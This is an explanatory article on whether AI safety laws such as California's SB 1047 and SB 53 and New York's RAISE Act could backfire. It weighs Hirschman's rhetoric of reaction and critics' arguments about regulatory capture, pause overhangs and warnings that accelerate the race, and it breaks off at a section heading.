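# Indirect effects of AI safety policy, and whether safety laws can backfire

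## What it means for a safety law to backfire

AI safety laws are meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. They typically require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to test those models, publish their plans for managing the risks and report accidents to the government. In the United States, state legislatures have done most of this lawmaking because Congress has not passed a law of its own. Companies react to these laws by lobbying, political parties take sides, and other governments adjust their plans. Some critics, including people who are very worried about AI, think these reactions could leave the world less safe than it would have been with no law.

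One example is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) counted it among the three most significant state bills on frontier AI. Its lead sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, was soon running for Congress, and he became the first target of Leading the Future, an industry super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to or coordinate with candidates). The group planned to spend over $100 million on the 2026 midterms (NOTUS, *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*). On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state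 AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws and directed Trump's advisers to draft a federal law overriding them. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act later that month. In June 2026 Bores lost his primary with 35% of the vote to the winner's 39%.

New York has a safety law it would otherwise lack, and the country has a rich and organised opposition to such laws. But the events that followed the RAISE Act are less clearly connected to it than their order suggests. The only state law Trump named in his order was Colorado's act against algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. State lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, so a White House that disliked state rules had many to object to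 besides the safety bills. Bores was the underdog from the start, and some observers thought the attacks only raised his profile, as Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reported. At the end of November 2026, none of the main attempts at a federal override had become a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). To say whether the RAISE Act backfired, one would have to know which of these later events it caused and what would have happened without it.

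A handful of measures come up throughout the debate:

- California's SB 1047, of 2024, would have made companies run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train, as Fortune (2024) reported. It would also have made developers liable for the gravest harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
- California's SB 53, of 2025, came from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It dropped the liability, kept to published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and became law.
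- New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.
- Federal preemption means a federal law or order that blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress normally puts a national rule in their place, as it did for trucking in 1994. A 2025 proposal to freeze state AI laws for ten years offered no such rule, and so went further than many of the big AI companies had asked, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.
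- Proposals for a pause would stop the training of more capable models, for a set time or until developers can show that going on is safe.

### Direct effects, reactions and the total

A *first-order effect* is what a policy does directly to the thing it targets, such as making a developer test a model. A *second-order effect* is what follows from how people, companies, parties or states react to the policy. Write D for the first-order effect on safety and R for all the second-order effects on safety added together. The total is then

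T = D + R

and the policy *backfires* when T is below zero, that is, when the policy's own goal ends up worse served than without the policy. People who argue about the "sign" of a policy are arguing about the sign of T. For a law that does some direct good, harmful side effects are not enough to make it backfire. R has to be negative and also bigger than D.

The economist Albert Hirschman (1988) discusses seatbelts in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*. Drivers who wear them may relax and cause some extra accidents, but he thought it quite unlikely that total deaths would rise. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that seatbelts save 100 lives a year and the added careless driving causes 20 deaths. Then D is 100, R is −20, and the law still saves 80 lives a year overall. It would backfire only if the added careless driving caused more than 100 deaths a year.

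In that definition, "without the policy" means what would have happened if nobody had passed the law. Conditions before the law are a poor substitute for this because AI models grow more capable every year. Danger can therefore rise after a safety law for unrelated reasons, and the law may still have kept it lower than it would have been. Similarly, R should not include opposition lobbying that would have happened anyway.

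A bill that fails has no first-order effect, so its total effect consists only of reactions, which can push in different directions. Within days of Newsom's veto, the defeat of SB 1047 had renewed calls for Congress to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024). Phillips-Robins and Singer attribute later state bills' shift from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. In Utah, the White House told a state Senate leader in February 2026 that a transparency bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia was "unfixable", and the bill died. Four months later Fiefia unseated a sitting Republican senator with 69.5% of the vote, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Many factors affect a primary, so Fiefia's win and Bores's loss are both weak evidence of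 what voters thought of their bills.

An expensive safety law has not necessarily backfired, since it may still do exactly what legislators wanted. The chief economist of CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and even if it is accurate, it measures what the state laws cost, not whether they make AI safer or more dangerous.

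### Merton and Hirschman

The sociologist Robert Merton began the scholarly study of such outcomes with a 1936 paper on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) summarises the causes Merton identified. People may know too little about a complex situation, or reason wrongly about it. They may want the intended result so badly that they ignore other effects, or hold a value that seems to demand action whatever the consequences. Finally, people may change their behaviour because of a published prediction about it.

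SB 1047 offers examples of the first kind. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ floating point operations (calculations) in training. Critics argued that a fixed threshold would become outdated, catching routine models while missing small ones that more efficient training had made dangerous. Wiener also misjudged the people involved. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quoted him as saying of the fight over his bill, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is." Merton's point about published predictions also applies to predictions of backfire. If enough people warn that a certain sort of bill will provoke a fight with the industry, legislators may heed the warning and write a different bill, which makes the warning look mistaken.

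Unanticipated consequences and backfire overlap only in part, because an unanticipated consequence can be welcome and a backfire can be entirely foreseeable. After 2025, for example, any sponsor of a frontier AI bill could expect opposition from a super PAC.

In a 1988 lecture that grew into the 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, Hirschman sorted two centuries of arguments against reform into three types, which he called perversity, futility and jeopardy.

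Perversity, an older name for backfire, is the claim that a reform moves society in the opposite direction from the one intended. Hirschman gives the textbook example of a cap on the price of bread, which leads millers to divert flour to other uses, sends some bread to the black market, and may raise the average price. The AI version of the claim is that state safety bills alarm the industry so much that it wins a federal ban on state rules, leaving fewer rules than if nobody had proposed the bills.

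Futility is the claim that a reform changes nothing that matters, so T is about zero. Critics can say this of laws that make developers publish safety plans, since the leading companies already publish some of that material. This criticism is only partly fair because, as Phillips-Robins and Singer point out, company practice was uneven and no law required it. SB 53, as it stood in July 2025, would also have made companies publish risk assessments for models they used only internally, which no major developer was then doing.

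Jeopardy is the claim that a reform, however desirable, endangers something else of value. Hirschman was thinking mainly of danger to earlier reforms that were still fragile; *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) extends the idea to any other goal, such as liberty or economic growth. Trump's order makes a clear jeopardy argument, that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and its companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. Taken as written, this is an argument about national power. It becomes a backfire argument only if one adds the premise that the world would be in more danger if a rival state led in AI than if American companies led under weaker rules. The two arguments are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

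Hirschman thought it hard to argue both that a reform would make the problem worse (perversity) and that it would change nothing (futility), and observed that different critics usually made the two arguments. For AI laws, the two can be compatible, because a law with no direct effect on what developers do can still provoke opposition or persuade the public that somebody has dealt with the problem.

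Hirschman thought that perverse effects do occur, but far less often than opponents of reform allege, and that a side effect more commonly cancels only part of the benefit. Most local accounts of a 1936 land reform in Colombia held that it had led landowners to evict the tenants it was supposed to help. Hirschman went through the historical record and concluded that critics had defamed the law, which had a variety of useful accomplishments. He also described what can happen when a government acts on a perversity argument. English reformers, convinced that poor relief encouraged idleness, restricted it in 1834 to workhouses designed to deter and shame, and the cruelty of the result discredited their argument for decades.

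These are selected examples, not a count of how often laws backfire, so they cannot show how likely a particular AI law is to do so. They are still a good reason to ask for evidence. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* similarly concludes that evidence sometimes supports the three arguments, but that they are often speculation. Hirschman offered a theoretical reason for optimism, arguing that policy-making is repetitive, so governments notice perverse tendencies and correct them. State legislators did something like that in the year after SB 1047. The argument is weaker where a mistake would be hard to undo. The proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, would have prevented this kind of correction.

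### Routes to backfire

If safety policy does backfire, it has to do so by some route. In June 2026 Elias Schmied, who knew of no good list of the ways in which work on AI safety might do harm, posted one to an online forum. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, ranged over technical research and the treatment of AI systems as well as law. The routes that concern policy are these:

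- Safety becomes a partisan cause. If one party takes it up, the other may oppose it for that reason, and rules then last only as long as a majority does. Schmied adds that activists can put people off the cause.
- Policy raises the risk of conflict between great powers, for instance if one state's attempt to limit AI abroad looks to another like an attempt to hold it down.
- Policy shifts power in a dangerous direction. Concentrating control of AI makes authoritarian rule more likely, while dispersing it gives more people the means to misuse it. Curl and Rozenshtein note a related difficulty, that decentralising the industry may make rules harder to enforce. Critics already accuse the AI company Anthropic of seeking rules that would handicap its competitors; the company replies that its proposals target firms earning more than $500 million a year, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington,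 Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*.
- Weak measures give false assurance. A company can satisfy a disclosure rule with a plan that protects nobody, and officials and the public may relax because the plan exists. In a comment on the post, Geoffrey Miller called the companies' use of safety work for show the most significant risk on the list.
- Warnings speed up the thing they warn about. Telling people that AI may become enormously powerful also tells investors, engineers and governments that it is worth building. Schmied writes that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

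Schmied deliberately left out the familiar worry that safety measures slow careful developers and let careless ones overtake them. He thought events had partly refuted it, since Anthropic had taken the lead and concern about China passing the United States had eased. Others still give it great weight, and Trump's order refers to a race. Schmied thought AI safety work had probably been good on balance so far. He put the chance at perhaps 60%, but said he held the number very loosely. He did not estimate the size of the effect from any single route, and people disagree about whether such effects can be added up.

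People fall roughly into three camps on whether safety laws can backfire. Some hold that regulation raises the danger because it concentrates power, slows the safer developers or gives a false sense of security. Others want safety rules but fear that mass campaigns for them would make AI a partisan issue, so they prefer to work through experts, narrow bills and allies in both parties. The third camp thinks the fear of backfire is overstated. It argues that the industry would fight any serious rule, that voters want rules, and that leaving AI unregulated also has indirect effects.

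## The case that regulation raises the danger

Many people who expect safety rules to backfire take the danger from AI seriously but distrust government. They expect ordinary political pressures to turn a sensible proposal into rules that make a catastrophe more likely. They mostly have strict rules in mind, such as licences, official approvals and bans on training. American lawmakers have so far passed much lighter rules, so recent events only partly test these arguments.

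### Rules that miss their target

1a3orn (2023), in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, makes the case through four short pieces of fiction. 1a3orn, who writes under a pseudonym, offers them as archetypes and not as forecasts, and designed some of them to be incompatible with one another. But if heavy regulation passes, 1a3orn strongly expects more than one of the patterns to appear. Without the fiction, the reasoning is this:

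1. Rules will aim at the wrong thing. Safety theorists disagree about what safety requires, and a law fixes one answer on the day it passes. In the story, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities which the standard tests missed. Her manager orders her to work on a small fault in recognising faces instead, because the regulator will not approve the model until the company fixes it.
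2. Rules will hold back safety research. An agency that rations computing power will design its forms around the big companies and defence contractors it already knows. A small group doing interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, fits none of the categories, and the agency turns it down.
3. Heavy rules will push development elsewhere. A frightened United States shuts its AI companies, and some researchers move to countries that it cannot afford to pressure. Within one to four years the technology is back where it was, but in places that care less about safety. The safety work that Americans did in the meantime, on weak systems, turns out to be useless.
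4. Rules will entrench the biggest companies. A licence requirement for models above a certain size outlaws the most useful open models, which anyone can download, study and modify. Everybody then has to buy from a few licensed firms, whose profits double.

1a3orn compares the first problem to institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on human subjects. 1a3orn also warns readers against fixing a story with a better clause before asking whether the new clause would go wrong in the same way.

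The first two steps assume that good safety researchers are scarce. Otherwise, a company that must fix its face recognition could hire somebody else and leave the worried researcher alone. If such researchers are scarce, the rule takes them from more useful work, and a company can become less safe while obeying the law. The third and fourth steps need opposite laws, one that closes the leading companies and one that makes them rich, so no single bill can be blamed for both dangers.

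Lawmakers can partly answer the first objection by letting developers choose the method. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both do this by requiring developers to publish a safety plan. A plan written by the company is less likely to lock in an outdated test, but the company can also write a weak one. An imperfect law that legislators can amend may also be a better starting point than none if the dangers arrive gradually, with accidents along the way.

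In the fourth story, the law against powerful open models arrives in 2025, but no such law passed in the United States that year or the next. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require no licence, and they place their duties on large developers, which spares the small firms that 1a3orn expected regulation to crush. The industry's super PAC has also been spending money to defeat a sponsor of such rules, which would be surprising if the companies expected the rules to give them a monopoly. This is evidence against the idea that existing laws entrench large companies, but it is little evidence about a licensing system, which nobody has tried.

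### What politicians do with a safety argument

1a3orn largely assumes that rules will go wrong. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) tries to explain why, starting from politicians' incentives. Politicians answer to voters in one country and face the next election within a few years. Most of the people whom a global catastrophe would harm live in other countries or have yet to be born, so politicians have little reason to protect them. Governments already treat public debt and climate change this way.

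Governments have strong reasons to compete with each other and to favour small, well-organised groups at everybody else's expense. Tabarrok therefore expects them to restrict private companies while racing to put AI into their armed forces, much as they regulated civilian nuclear power strictly while building thousands of warheads. He also expects them to favour domestic copyright holders and professional lobbies.

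On this view, advocates raise the alarm and other people decide how to respond. Tabarrok's example is a Senate hearing in May 2023, where Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

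Even a successful campaign can produce laws that later work against its goals. The American environmental movement of the 1970s won about as much as any campaign could hope for, including the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's effects before approving it. According to Tabarrok, the act now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and it obstructs the move away from fossil fuels. He thinks AI safety advocates should not expect to do much better, especially as many want a similar permit system.

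The best reply is that the average record of regulation is weak evidence of how the best-designed rule would perform. Laws against leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals did roughly what their sponsors wanted. Anyone who argues that AI laws will resemble the environmental act would have to show that such failures are more common than these successes, or more like the AI case. Advocates also rarely get to choose between a bad set of policies and none. Germany's support for solar research in the early 2000s did a great deal of good, and its advocates did not have to support the country's restrictions on nuclear power. Other people will push for bad AI rules whatever safety advocates do. Tabarrok accepted much of this but held that even narrow advocacy spreads fear of AI that others can use to justify worse measures.

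His point about armies is weaker. A government can restrict companies and fund military AI, or do either without the other. Since companies do most of the basic science, rules that slow them down would probably slow military uses too.

Tabarrok also claimed that companies look further ahead than politicians. A farmer about to retire will not exhaust the soil, because the damage would lower the price of the farm. The farmer bears that loss, but an AI company that causes a catastrophe can lose no more than the company is worth, however great the harm to everybody else. Its share price will therefore reflect only a small part of the danger. Tabarrok agrees that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but doubts that governments will improve them.

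Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong, but think an unregulated race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, would be worse. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to justifying a bad remedy by arguing that having no remedy would be worse. He said strict controls might themselves cause a disaster, either through totalitarian rule or because governments turn out to be worse than companies at making AI safe. Kokotajlo answered that the same objection would count against operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. The strength of that comparison depends on how dangerous an unregulated race would be.

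Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a strict licensing system would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe but add a 10-percentage-point risk of permanent dictatorship. Someone who puts the original risk at 80% expects the system to lower the total to about 50%, and should support it. Someone who starts at 10% expects it to raise the total to about 15%, and should oppose it. They disagree about whether the law would reduce the total risk, even if they agree on all its effects. This is why Ngo thought that people with estimates of 10% and people with estimates of over 80%, who had long been natural allies, might no longer be.

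Kokotajlo did not defend regulation in general. He thought it quite likely that the big companies would capture the rules, and disappointment over this was part of why he left OpenAI. At a minimum, he proposed that developers tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project. He also wanted them to publish the goals and limits they intend their models to have, with their reasons for thinking the models have them.

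The laws passed in California and New York are a partial version of this. Politics weakened the drafts that followed SB 1047, but Tabarrok predicted a different failure, in which a safety law ends up serving some other purpose. He came closer to predicting the tone of federal policy, since Trump's December 2025 order treats AI as a contest between nations.

### Why a pause could end in a jump

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose examines the most drastic proposal, an AI pause. Belrose distinguishes the pause campaigners want from the one governments would probably adopt. The realistic version would cover some Western countries but not others. It would stop the training of larger models but not the development of better chips, which have too many other uses for a ban to be popular. It would end when political pressure forced it to, whether or not researchers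 had finished their work.

Part of Belrose's objection concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers make progress by watching a model misbehave, correcting it and watching again. During a pause they could do this only with models no stronger than GPT-4, then the most capable available, which she thought was already fairly well aligned. She points to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on and worked on theory and small experiments instead. She thinks the results were useless at best and often misleading.

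The other part is the overhang, the unused hardware and know-how that builds up while training stops. Her argument goes in five steps:

1. During the pause, chips keep improving. Between 2006 and 2021 the amount of computation that a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years.
2. If that continues, the same money buys 2^(t/2.5) times as much computation after t years. That is 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times after twenty.
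3. When the pause ends, developers can use the whole improvement at once, so AI capabilities leap where they would otherwise have climbed.
4. A leap is more dangerous than a climb. When each model is only slightly stronger than the last, people can use older, well-tested models to help check the new one, and they have time to correct mistakes. Belrose thinks almost all of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden leaps.
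5. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but not completely, because the computing power that developers may legally use would still grow faster than it would have done without a pause. She also doubts that governments would manage a gradual exit while countries outside the pause were catching up.

If only some countries paused AI development, Belrose expects that their least cautious researchers would go to work for foreign companies and that illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad. Safety researchers at home would need official permission for their experiments. Countries that had paused might be tempted to attack those that had not. A worldwide pause would avoid some of these problems, but Belrose also opposes that, because the body enforcing it would need so much power that it might become a permanent tyranny.

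The overhang argument is about how fast AI would improve after a pause. Without a ten-year pause, developers would have had the same better chips, along with larger budgets and better software, so AI would probably still be less capable when the pause ended than it would have been without one. The pause does harm overall only if the sudden catch-up does more harm than the delay does good. Whether it does depends heavily on the length of the pause. By Belrose's own formula, a six-month pause, the length proposed in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, leaves developers with about 15% more computation per dollar, and a one-year pause leaves them with about 32% more.

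In the debate over Tabarrok's essay, Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause, begun right around the arrival of AGI, would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. If he is even roughly right, a short, well-timed pause gets much of the benefit with very little of the overhang. Matthew Barnett, who is sceptical of pauses, argued that a year's delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, because about 0.7% of the world's people die each year and advanced AI might have saved some of them. Kokotajlo thought that it would cut the risk by more than ten points. Barnett found a 0.7-point reduction plausible but was unpersuaded by the explanations he had heard of how a pause would achieve it.

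The formula also omits two opposing effects. Ideas for better training methods would accumulate alongside the chips, making the eventual jump bigger. But AI companies are now among the largest buyers of advanced chips, so a ban on training would remove some of the funding for better ones.

Belrose's comparison with the years before 2020 is unconvincing because nobody had paused anything then, and the field had little to study. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, whose inner workings they hardly understood. How much they could have learned from it depends on how hard alignment is, and Belrose is optimistic about that. She argues that developers can inspect and adjust every connection in an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a brain, and that training will therefore tend to remove hidden hostile aims. Someone who doubts this will value extra time more.

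In the forum debate on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, one critic called a national pause a stop-gap that would enable stronger international regulation. Belrose answered that calling it a stop-gap does not guarantee a treaty, and that one has to ask whether the pause would be worse than nothing without one. On another site, a reader rejected Belrose's view that advocates of a moratorium bear the burden of proof, arguing that most technologies carry practically no risk of catastrophe, while AI may carry a good deal. The same reader thought the dispute depended on whether other countries would join, which is partly a question about China.

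No government has imposed a pause, so her main prediction is untested, but one of her premises has held up well. She wrote that cheaper hardware would make even existing models stronger, because they could consider many ideas and check their work before answering. Since 2024 developers have built models that do this, with large gains in mathematics and programming, although these models needed new training as well as more computation. A pause that stopped only the training of larger models would not have stopped all progress.

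### Whether warnings speed up the race

The arguments so far concern what happens once governments act. Ben Landau-Taylor, an analyst of industrial economics, argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that the damage begins earlier, when people try to persuade governments to act. He sees no good reason to expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) soon, but he focuses his criticism on the strategy of the people who do.

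To convince officials that AI could destroy humanity, an advocate must first convince them that it is achievable and enormously powerful. Landau-Taylor argues that for a hundred years the United States has responded to every such technology by funding its development for military purposes. He expects officials who accept the warning to want the technology, and the campaign for regulation to end with the same researchers working in military laboratories. He also does not think a delay would help, because American institutions have been getting less competent and may handle AI worse in ten years than they would today.

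Landau-Taylor's evidence is that this has already happened once, with entrepreneurs instead of officials. He says the first investor in DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, was Peter Thiel, a donor to the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on the danger of superintelligence. He also says that OpenAI's founders drew on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that a Future of Life Institute conference on AI safety in January 2015 directly prompted them to found it. He reports that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement whether their warnings might speed up the research, and both agreed that this was entirely plausible.

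*Book Review*, an online review of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, supports the account of DeepMind. According to the review, Shane Legg took his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a gathering of believers in superintelligence, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced the pair to Thiel.

The conference may have brought OpenAI's founders together, but it did not give Altman the idea for OpenAI. Two of the other founders, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, appear among the conference participants listed by the Future of Life Institute. Musk signed the open letter on safety that came out of the meeting, as did Yudkowsky and all three founders of DeepMind, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The Spectator's *The end is nigh* recounts that Altman later called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. But Fortune (2025) reports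 Altman's recollection that he was already telling people in 2014 that he wanted to start an AGI effort.

The founders' emails suggest a more specific motive. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman writes to Musk in May 2015 that it is almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he adds that safety should be a "first-class requirement". Musk worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. So the founders had accepted the warnings, decided that AI development couldn't be stopped, and set out to beat a rival that the same circle of people had helped to fund. This is close to what Landau-Taylor says, and in one respect it is worse for the people who gave the warnings,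 because it happened twice.

This history does not show how much sooner powerful AI arrived because of the warnings. Big companies already wanted the researchers badly. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, told Musk that Facebook had verbally offered one of their recruits about $1.25 million a year. Without the warnings, Google and Facebook might have led the field a little later and with less interest in safety. The conference also led Musk to fund a $10 million research programme on AI's safety and future effects, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group. The history suggests that the warnings helped create two of the leading AI companies, but the warnings' effect on the total danger is unknown.

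The step from entrepreneurs to governments drew several objections in the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. Most advocates of delay want time for technical work on alignment, which accumulates even while institutions decline. Most policy groups ask for transparency and safety research, not a pause. One reader argued that government money would help safety more than the race, because the world was spending about $0.1 billion a year on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable. On those figures, an extra billion would multiply safety spending elevenfold but raise capabilities spending by half a percent. This assumes that officials would spend the billion on safety, which Landau-Taylor denies. On another forum, a reader agreed with some of his criticisms but thought that slower development would leave more time to respond to the smaller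 disasters likely to come first.

Another LessWrong reader drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. The reader argued that safety advocates stayed away from governments and talked to Silicon Valley in large part because they had long believed governments would respond to warnings by militarising AI. If that is right, the fear that warning governments would backfire helped to cause a different backfire.

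Landau-Taylor's prediction about Washington has partly come true. By the end of 2025 the White House did regard AI as a prize to be won, and it was trying to clear regulation out of the companies' way. It had not taken over their research, and a year later private companies still build the leading models. Safety advocates probably weren't what persuaded the White House, either. The case made in Trump's order rests on rivalry with other countries, and the companies' commercial success had by then made the power of AI obvious to people who had never heard of Yudkowsky.

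## The case for safety rules without mass politics

Some people who worry about backfire want safety rules but oppose winning them through a mass movement, because they expect a movement to ask for the wrong rules and make the right ones harder to pass. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht has made the fullest case for this view in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), a response to campaigners who had lost patience with persuading officials and wanted voters to put pressure on them. At the time, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, and PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the training of stronger models, had just made national headlines in Britain by targeting Google DeepMind.

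### What a movement does to its own cause

Leicht thinks that people join a movement for a vague idea and a specific demand, and judge its success by that demand. Changing the demand can feel like betrayal and often splits the group. But useful demands on AI keep changing. They depend, for example, on how good Chinese models are and on whether a model gets its abilities from its first round of training, from later training or from extra computation while it answers. By 2025, a movement founded to stop AI at the level of GPT-4 would have been campaigning for something unworkable.

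Progress is also hard to see because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Everyone can count road deaths, which lets road safety campaigners move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits. Some apparent victories for AI safety may also be defeats. Leicht gives the example of a company that stops releasing its strongest models and uses them only internally. Campaigners might celebrate, although outsiders would then have less influence over the most capable systems.

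Leicht's model of a successful movement is Britain's campaign to leave the European Union, which united people with many different reasons behind a single goal and could not easily switch to another. A reader replied that much of the same coalition had since regrouped around migration under the same leader, and that it blamed elites for thwarting Brexit. So movements can change their demands, but the reader thought this strengthened Leicht's conclusion, because demands that keep growing seldom make good policy.

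A movement could also support safety rules in general and leave the details to experts. Leicht thinks this would fail because politicians want credit for what they do, and if supporters cannot tell a useful law from a useless one, a politician can get the same credit for whichever is easier to pass. This is a real danger, but the expert-led approach has not avoided it either, since the state laws that have passed are the ones that required the least of developers.

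Vague aims also make a movement easy to take over. Few people will march over a complicated argument about losing control of AI, so organisers have to recruit people already worried about jobs, the environment, inequality or the power of technology companies. These causes have simpler demands and more supporters, and Leicht expects those supporters to eventually set the movement's agenda.

Leicht also thinks the public already favours regulation, and that organising this support would make it look fake. He argues that senators voted down the ten-year freeze on state AI laws because they believed ordinary people objected to it. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Senator Marsha Blackburn voiced those objections. In Leicht's view, politicians care about an anti-AI group with 5,000 votes mainly because many more people may feel the same way, and they will stop treating the group as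 a sign of public feeling if they learn that a foundation paid to create it. He says senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching where safety funders' money went and dismissing much of the advocacy it paid for.

Finally, Leicht expects the public to blame moderate experts for whatever the campaigners do. Research on other movements suggests that loud activists can help moderates if people can tell the two apart. He doubts that people could do so in AI safety, since few outsiders know the field and the same donors would often fund both groups.

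He would prefer a mixture of narrow groups that each speak for one constituency, such as unions campaigning on jobs and artists on copyright. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material. A scandal in one group would do little damage to the others. But the charge of manufactured support applies to them too. If a few donors who care about extinction pay for a youth group, an artists' group and a workers' group, a hostile official can call them fronts, and that would be fairer than saying it of PauseAI, which is open about its aim in its name.

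### Why attention costs precision

Leicht's *Seductive Salience* (2026) extends the argument from movements to salience, or how much voters and politicians notice and care about an issue. Once an issue is prominent, he argues, politicians use it to make the case they were already making. Opponents of big corporations treat AI as another corporate abuse, and opponents of social media treat it as an extension of social media's harms. How hard they push depends on how voters feel about the economy and what else is in the news, and only loosely on how dangerous AI is. If unemployment rises for an unrelated reason, people will blame AI. Its benefits will mostly arrive as faster growth, which few people will credit to AI. The risks that worry Leicht most, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

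The case for safety rules without mass politics fits a theory in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. A small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups may handle an issue as a technical matter and change policy in small steps. Or the issue may enter general party politics, where policy changes suddenly and for ideological reasons.

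A contributor to the EA Forum, a website about doing the most good possible, has applied this theory to AI safety. The contributor is not an expert and used language models to find and summarise research and draft recommendations, so the post is more useful for its ideas than as evidence. Its main example is American gun control, which experts mostly treated as a question of crime prevention until 1977. That year the National Rifle Association shifted its focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms, and states have since passed more extreme laws in both directions. Even so, both parties still widely support some rules, such as stopping people under domestic violence restraining orders from buying guns. Partisan conflict can therefore leave some agreed measures intact. How much it would harm AI safety depends on how many measures one thinks safety requires.

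Leicht does not want to keep every AI issue quiet. He sorts them by how much precision they need and whether anything can happen without public pressure:

| Issue | Approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules for frontier developers | Keep it quiet | A badly made rule could do more harm than none |
| International treaties | Keep it quiet | Negotiators need room to make complicated trades |
| Large-scale redistribution if AI takes jobs | Accept a public fight | It will not pass without public pressure |
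| Stopping a federal freeze on state laws | Use public anger | Opponents need to agree only on saying no |

When a public fight is coming anyway, he advises preparing good policies that politicians will want to campaign on. For instance, someone who expects a backlash over jobs could persuade populists that raising taxes on all corporate income is as popular as a special tax on the output of AI models, and much better policy.

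His case for keeping safety rules quiet depends on the claim in the first row, which he supports with the example of heavy-handed rules that push companies to keep their best models in-house. The case is less convincing for the laws that states have actually passed, because an imprecise disclosure rule may waste effort without adding much danger. *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes California's SB 53 as not very harmful and in many ways good, though it also says that hostility between the two camps was making compromise impossible.

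Leicht also concedes that some people have a reason to want volatile politics, in which public attention makes both very good and very bad laws more likely. People who think a moderate law will leave humanity facing almost certain disaster have little to lose by gambling on a sweeping one.

Some supporters of a pause share Landau-Taylor's worry that warnings make governments want the technology. One wrote on the EA Forum that they were about 50:50 on whether campaigning for a pause did more good than harm. A reader replied that the race between companies was already enough to end the world, and that governments joining it might even slow it down by dividing up the talent and hardware. The supporter answered that attention to AI could still grow a great deal, so the direction of advocacy still mattered.

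### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

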